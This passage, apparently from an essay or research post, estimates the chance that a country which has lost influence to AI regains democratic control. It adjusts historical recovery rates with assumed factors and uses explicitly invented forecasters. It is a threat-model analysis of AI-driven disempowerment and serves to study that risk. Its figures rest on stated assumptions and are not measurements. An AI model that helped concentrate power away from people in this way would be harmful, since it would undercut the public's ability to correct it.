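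The oil states suggest a value for the factor that applies when a government needs its taxpayers less. They had a 27 percent chance of becoming democracies over 20 years, compared with 53 percent for other autocracies. The odds are 0.37 and 1.13, so the factor is about one third. Researchers who think oil has no such effect would use 1. States run by AI might need people even less than oil states do, which would justify a factor below one third.

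No comparable figure exists for how much AI might help, so the next table uses assumed values for it. The time limits are also assumed, and the forecasters are invented.

| | Optimist | Middle | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available for correction | No added limit | Ten years | Five years |
| Historical rate for that time | 40% | 30% | 12% |
| Factor for needing people less | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
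| Factor for AI's help | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Forecast chance of correction | 67% | 24% | 4% |

For the middle forecaster, a rate of 30 percent means odds of 0.43. Halving these odds and multiplying by 1.5 gives 0.32, which is a probability of 24 percent.

The estimate has no factor for damage to courts and elections, because the historical rate already comes from cases in which governments damaged them. Adding one would count that damage twice, unless AI damaged them more than a typical elected autocrat does. Multiplying the factors assumes that they don't overlap. If AI gives society less time mainly because it makes workers unnecessary so quickly, the time limit and the first factor partly overlap, and the pessimist's 4 percent is too low.

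The statistical uncertainty matters less than the choice of assumptions. Varying the 40 percent across its whole interval, from 31 to 50 percent, moves the middle forecast between 18 and 31 percent, whereas the three sets of assumptions produce forecasts from 4 to 67 percent. Collecting another hundred declines would therefore do little to reduce the disagreement among these forecasters.

Each forecast applies to one country that has already lost a good deal of influence to AI, and uses V-Dem's lenient definition of correction. The definition matters about as much as the assumptions. If the middle forecaster started from the 9 percent of declines that ended in a lasting democracy, the result would be about 7 percent, even without a time limit.

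Researchers should be able to replace some of the assumed factors with measured ones. For example, regulators differ in how much they use AI, so researchers could compare how often they fix the problems they find. If those using AI fixed 60 percent within a year and the others fixed 40 percent, the factor would be 2.25 and the middle forecast would rise from 24 to 33 percent. The comparison would need to account for the fact that well-run regulators may adopt AI first, since they would probably have fixed more problems anyway.
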